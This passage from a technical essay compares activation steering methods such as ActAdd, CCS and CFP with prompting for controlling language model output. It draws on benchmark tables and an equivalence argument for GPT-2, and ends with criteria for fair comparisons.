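The difference-of-means method applies ActAdd's idea to more data, subtracting the average activation of 72 texts without the concept from that of 72 texts with it. ReFT-r1 trains its vector to make the model more likely to write the example texts. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train few parameters.

Prompting beat every method that Wu and colleagues class as steering. LoReFT, however, could also count as an activation method, since it trains a small change to the activations without changing the model's weights, and it matched prompting on the smaller model. The fixed vectors did badly even though the researchers tuned their strength for each concept, trying 14 strengths on five instructions and using the best one on five others.

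Eshraghi and colleagues' results can also seem to favour prompting. They steered the base version of Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Two language models then chose between each answer and the unsteered model's, so a score of 50% means no preference.

| Method | Preferred, GPT-5 mini | Preferred, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
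| Unsteered | – | – | 23.0 | 0.91 |
| Prompting | 42.4% | 46.3% | 23.5 | 0.90 |
| Steering every token | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 | 0.68 |
| Random half of tokens | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 | 0.81 |
| CFP, half of tokens | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 | 0.89 |
| CLABS, half of tokens | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 | 0.90 |

Steering every token produced text with 75% higher perplexity than prompting and much more repetition. But the judges didn't clearly prefer prompting. Claude rated prompting 1.4 points higher than steering every token, and GPT-5 mini rated it 0.8 points lower, with error margins of nearly 3 points. Steering only half of the tokens with CFP or CLABS scored 9 to 15 points higher than prompting.

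These preferences measure side effects rather than control. Another method, which steered 20% of tokens, had the highest score with GPT-5 mini (58.6%) but changed the attribute very little. CFP and CLABS changed the attributes more than prompting did except at the smallest budgets, even though the researchers had refined the prompts over several rounds.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues make a stronger case for steering. Their method, CCS, tries to remove irrelevant features from a steering vector. If most of the example texts for "joy" are about holidays, a plain difference of means will also steer towards holidays. CCS compares the examples with those of several other classes and keeps only the directions in which the target class varies more than the others.

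When the researchers deliberately gave about 90% of the examples similar topics, the score of the uncorrected vector fell by 46%, while CCS lost only 12%. They then compared CCS with prompting on three instruction-tuned models. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Truthful answers | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
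| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Scores are out of 100, except for AxBench, where the maximum is 2. CCS and the plain difference of means each beat prompting on three of the four benchmarks. The personality and emotion results include only settings with fluency and relevance above 85%, so CCS didn't get its higher scores there by damaging the text.

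But the prompts were short and generic, such as "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses." The prompt for truthful answers made Gemma perform worse than with no prompt, so a better one probably exists. Xenos and colleagues put much more work into the steering methods, choosing their settings separately for each concept. With the same settings for every concept, CCS's scores on Gemma fell to 89.3, 0.70, 76.5 and 88.7, still higher than prompting's on the same three benchmarks.

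The kind of attribute may explain why the benchmarks disagree. AxBench's concepts are often specific words or things, which an instruction can name. The way a conscientious or fearful person writes is harder to describe in one sentence, but example texts can show it. This explanation fits the result for truthful answers less well, because "answer truthfully" is a simple instruction.

### Why GPT-2 may give a different answer

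A prompt can be described as an activation addition at layer 0, the point where the model has turned tokens into vectors but no layer has processed them. Suppose a text starts with a space. If $e(w)$ is the vector for token $w$ and $q$ is the vector that marks the first position, the model starts with $e(\text{space})+q$. Adding the difference between "weddings" and the space with $c=1$ gives:

$$e(\text{space})+q+\big(e(\text{weddings})-e(\text{space})\big)=e(\text{weddings})+q$$

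ActAdd with $l=0$ and $c=1$ is equivalent to a one-word prompt, because the model receives exactly what it would have received if the text had started with "weddings". A longer prompt works the same way, with more spaces to replace. Any other layer or coefficient generally gives activations that no prompt can produce. If a developer's search includes $l=0$ and $c=1$, the best setting it finds will do at least as well as the prompt on the texts used for the search.

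It is unclear how much activation-level control improves on prompting, but this probably depends on the model's training. Instruction tuning adjusts all the layers so that a request entering at layer 0 produces the requested behaviour, so prompting an instruction-tuned model may already be close to the best option. GPT-2 had no such training, so a request may have little effect on its output, even if adding a vector at layer 6 can still change the topic.

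Turner and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 XL by adding two different vectors at layer 20. The difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 0 had little or no effect, while the difference at layer 20 produced an angry rant. The processing between those layers evidently contributes a lot, but the comparison isn't exact because vectors are much shorter in the earliest layers.

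The ActAdd paper also compares the method with putting the word "weddings" before every sentence in the web text. On wedding-related sentences, ActAdd reduced GPT-2 XL's perplexity by 12.5% and the prompt reduced it by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the prompt raised perplexity by 13%, while ActAdd left it almost unchanged. This favours ActAdd, but the single word "weddings" is an unnatural prompt for a sentence about tax, for example, and a mention of weddings in normal prose might raise perplexity less.

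The AxBench results suggest that model size also affects the comparison. Prompting improved from 0.71 to 1.07 between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, while ReFT-r1 and the fixed vectors hardly changed. If this trend extends to smaller models, prompting should have little or no advantage on GPT-2 XL, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that. In tests on base models by Eshraghi and colleagues, selective steering usually beat prompting, which is consistent with this prediction.

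However, GPT-2 responds better to examples than to instructions, and none of these steering papers tested it with prompts that contain examples. Steering may well work better than an instruction like "Write something positive" but worse than a prompt with five good examples.

### What a fair comparison needs

All the methods should run on the same model weights. A developer who has only GPT-2 can't use the prompting result from an instruction-tuned model. If both versions of a model are available, comparing a steered base model with a prompted chat model may be useful in practice, but it also measures the effect of instruction tuning.

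Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. On AxBench, the steering methods could choose from 14 strengths for each concept, but prompting had only one prompt. An equal test would choose the best of 14 prompts using the same five instructions. Researchers would then have to score every method on new openings, because the best of 14 attempts looks better than it is on the texts used to choose it.

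Researchers should compare control at about equal fluency, which they can do by adjusting the controller's strength until its text is as fluent as the prompted text. In the test on Gemma, CLABS with half of the tokens comes close, with a perplexity of 23.9 compared with 23.5 for prompting. Researchers should also check Dist-n.

Researchers should score all the texts with the same scorer at the same time. Scores copied from other papers can mislead even when the scorer has the same name, because a scorer can change, as Perspective API has. The ActAdd tables show that sampling settings also affect the results. The scorer also shouldn't be the classifier that labelled a method's training data.

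Finally, a comparison should account for how much labelled data each method uses. ActAdd needs two prompts, the vectors in AxBench used 144 texts per concept, and LiSeCo's toxicity probes used 24,000. A few-shot prompt should be able to use the same examples, but GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens fits only about 30 of them at 30 tokens each. When there is more data than that, the natural baseline is a method that can learn from all of it, such as fine-tuning or a soft prompt. On AxBench, LoRA and LoReFT used only the 72 positive texts for each concept and still scored higher on average than every steering vector.
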